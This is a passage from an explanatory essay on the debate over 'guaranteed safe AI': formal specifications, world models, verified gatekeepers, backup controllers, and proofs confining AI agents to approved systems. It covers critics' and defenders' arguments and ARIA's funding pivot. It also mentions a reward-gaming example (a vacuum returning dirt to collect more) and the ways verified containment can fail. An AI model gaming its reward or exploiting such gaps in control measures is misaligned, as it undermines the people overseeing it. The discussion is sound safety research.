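Learning a reward from human behaviour has the same ambiguity as learning a formula from demonstrations. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data of most kinds does not remove the ambiguity, and that people usually can't interpret the learned function. A written formula at least makes an omission visible. A nurse who reads "it may crash afterwards" can object before the robot arrives, but nobody could find that permission in a neural network's weights.

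A formula can also be fully satisfied. A robot told to have the floor clean by six o'clock gains nothing by going further once it has done so, whereas the vacuum cleaner can always collect more dirt by putting some back. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications for this reason. The benefit depends on how engineers use the formula, since a Pmax query keeps searching for a higher probability however small the gain, while a threshold lets the search stop once it is met.

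An incomplete requirement can still be worth guaranteeing. A car guaranteed never to hit a pedestrian may drive rudely, but few people would give up the guarantee for that reason. Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow guarantees, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

People can mistake a narrow guarantee for a broad one. In their survey of language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, where the proof is correct but the formula has the wrong meaning. They found no single approach that avoids false approvals, covers all safe plans, handles large tasks, preserves the instruction's meaning in the formula, and still lets agents get their work done. An owner who publishes a guarantee can reduce the danger by also publishing the formula, the definitions of its labels, and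 a few undesirable runs that the formula permits.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from robots in known buildings to powerful AI in general. They propose using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves a quantitative statement about the two. For the delivery robot, these are the MDP, the formula and the model checker.

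"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. "Not crash until goal" fits level 3, which covers hand-written formulas for limited properties. Adding labels from a neural network raises it to level 4. Most of the paper's examples, such as household robots that must not harm anyone, would need more than a crash label.

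Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers who used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

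In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof about a world model doesn't solve the problem, because the developers now have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time examining specific threats directly, though he still wants formal verification to be one of several methods.

Part of this dispute rests on a misunderstanding of the label "harmful". A reader's comment on Dickson's essay objects that the 2024 paper describes synthesisers that cannot make *certain* pathogens, and that a machine can refuse the sequences on a list without simulating a body. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, likewise proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of permitted sequences and that a verified "gatekeeper" in front of the machine refuse all others. A proof can show that the gatekeeper enforces the list, but the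 board must still judge whether the approved sequences are harmless.

The paper accepts as a "guarantee" either a failure rate of zero or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and it allows for errors in the model. In another misunderstanding, Dickson takes the proposal to promise only failure rates of zero. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Someone has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000, so even a good model supports guarantees only over short runs.

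*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) agrees that every guarantee is about a model and that the approach will not capture all human intentions, but argues that it does not have to. Engineers can specify which states a system must not enter and state its task separately, as a reach-avoid problem. The model can be a sound over-approximation, which includes everything that could really happen and perhaps more, so it does not have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, it can allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to two metres per second, without a theory of where pedestrians want to go.

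She also describes a design that needs only short predictions. An advanced controller drives the system, and a simple backup controller can bring it back to safety. Before each step, a program checks whether the backup could still recover after the next two steps. If not, the program switches to the backup. A neural network could steer a delivery robot this way, as long as the robot's brakes can always stop it in time.

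The main disagreement is about whether a sound model of a complicated environment can also be useful. Under the cautious model of the pedestrian, the robot can make a delivery in an empty corridor, but in a crowded lobby it can only stay where it is, which makes the guarantee correct but worthless. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that models can feasibly be both sound and informative "risible", and describes the programme as "vaporware". Another commenter answers that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test it. Argument alone cannot settle this, because a sound model may be useful for a power grid but not for a conversation.

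Ammann herself excludes chatbots and other systems whose effects depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of AI in general to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees, especially for critical infrastructure, would leave society less exposed to a dangerous AI system. The two sides therefore also disagree about how much of the total risk a formula can address.

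They also disagree about timing. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but to help much less with building models and writing specifications, and thinks an AI that could do those tasks would arrive too late to be useful. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write both models and specifications, for example by suggesting cases that the current formula overlooks. In her 2026 thesis, she writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must be able to audit them.

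By then ARIA, which supports the programme with £59 million, had changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to train specialised ones. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme will now produce less evidence on whether the critics were right about physical systems, but the change does not show that they were, because the reasons for it concern politics and the speed of AI progress.

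The two sides largely agree about software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, but it lists proofs about AI-written code and containment measures among promising directions. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use.

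Labels are less of a problem in this field, because a computer records many of the relevant facts exactly. Checking whether a program has written to a file, for example, requires no camera and little judgement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proofs that an AI agent can act only within approved systems and that limits on copying data out of them always hold. It expects AI-written code to make such proofs practical on a large scale, but accepts that they cannot remove every risk. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. An agent that provably never leaves a hospital's booking system can also still cancel the wrong patient's operation, unless the specification forbids it.
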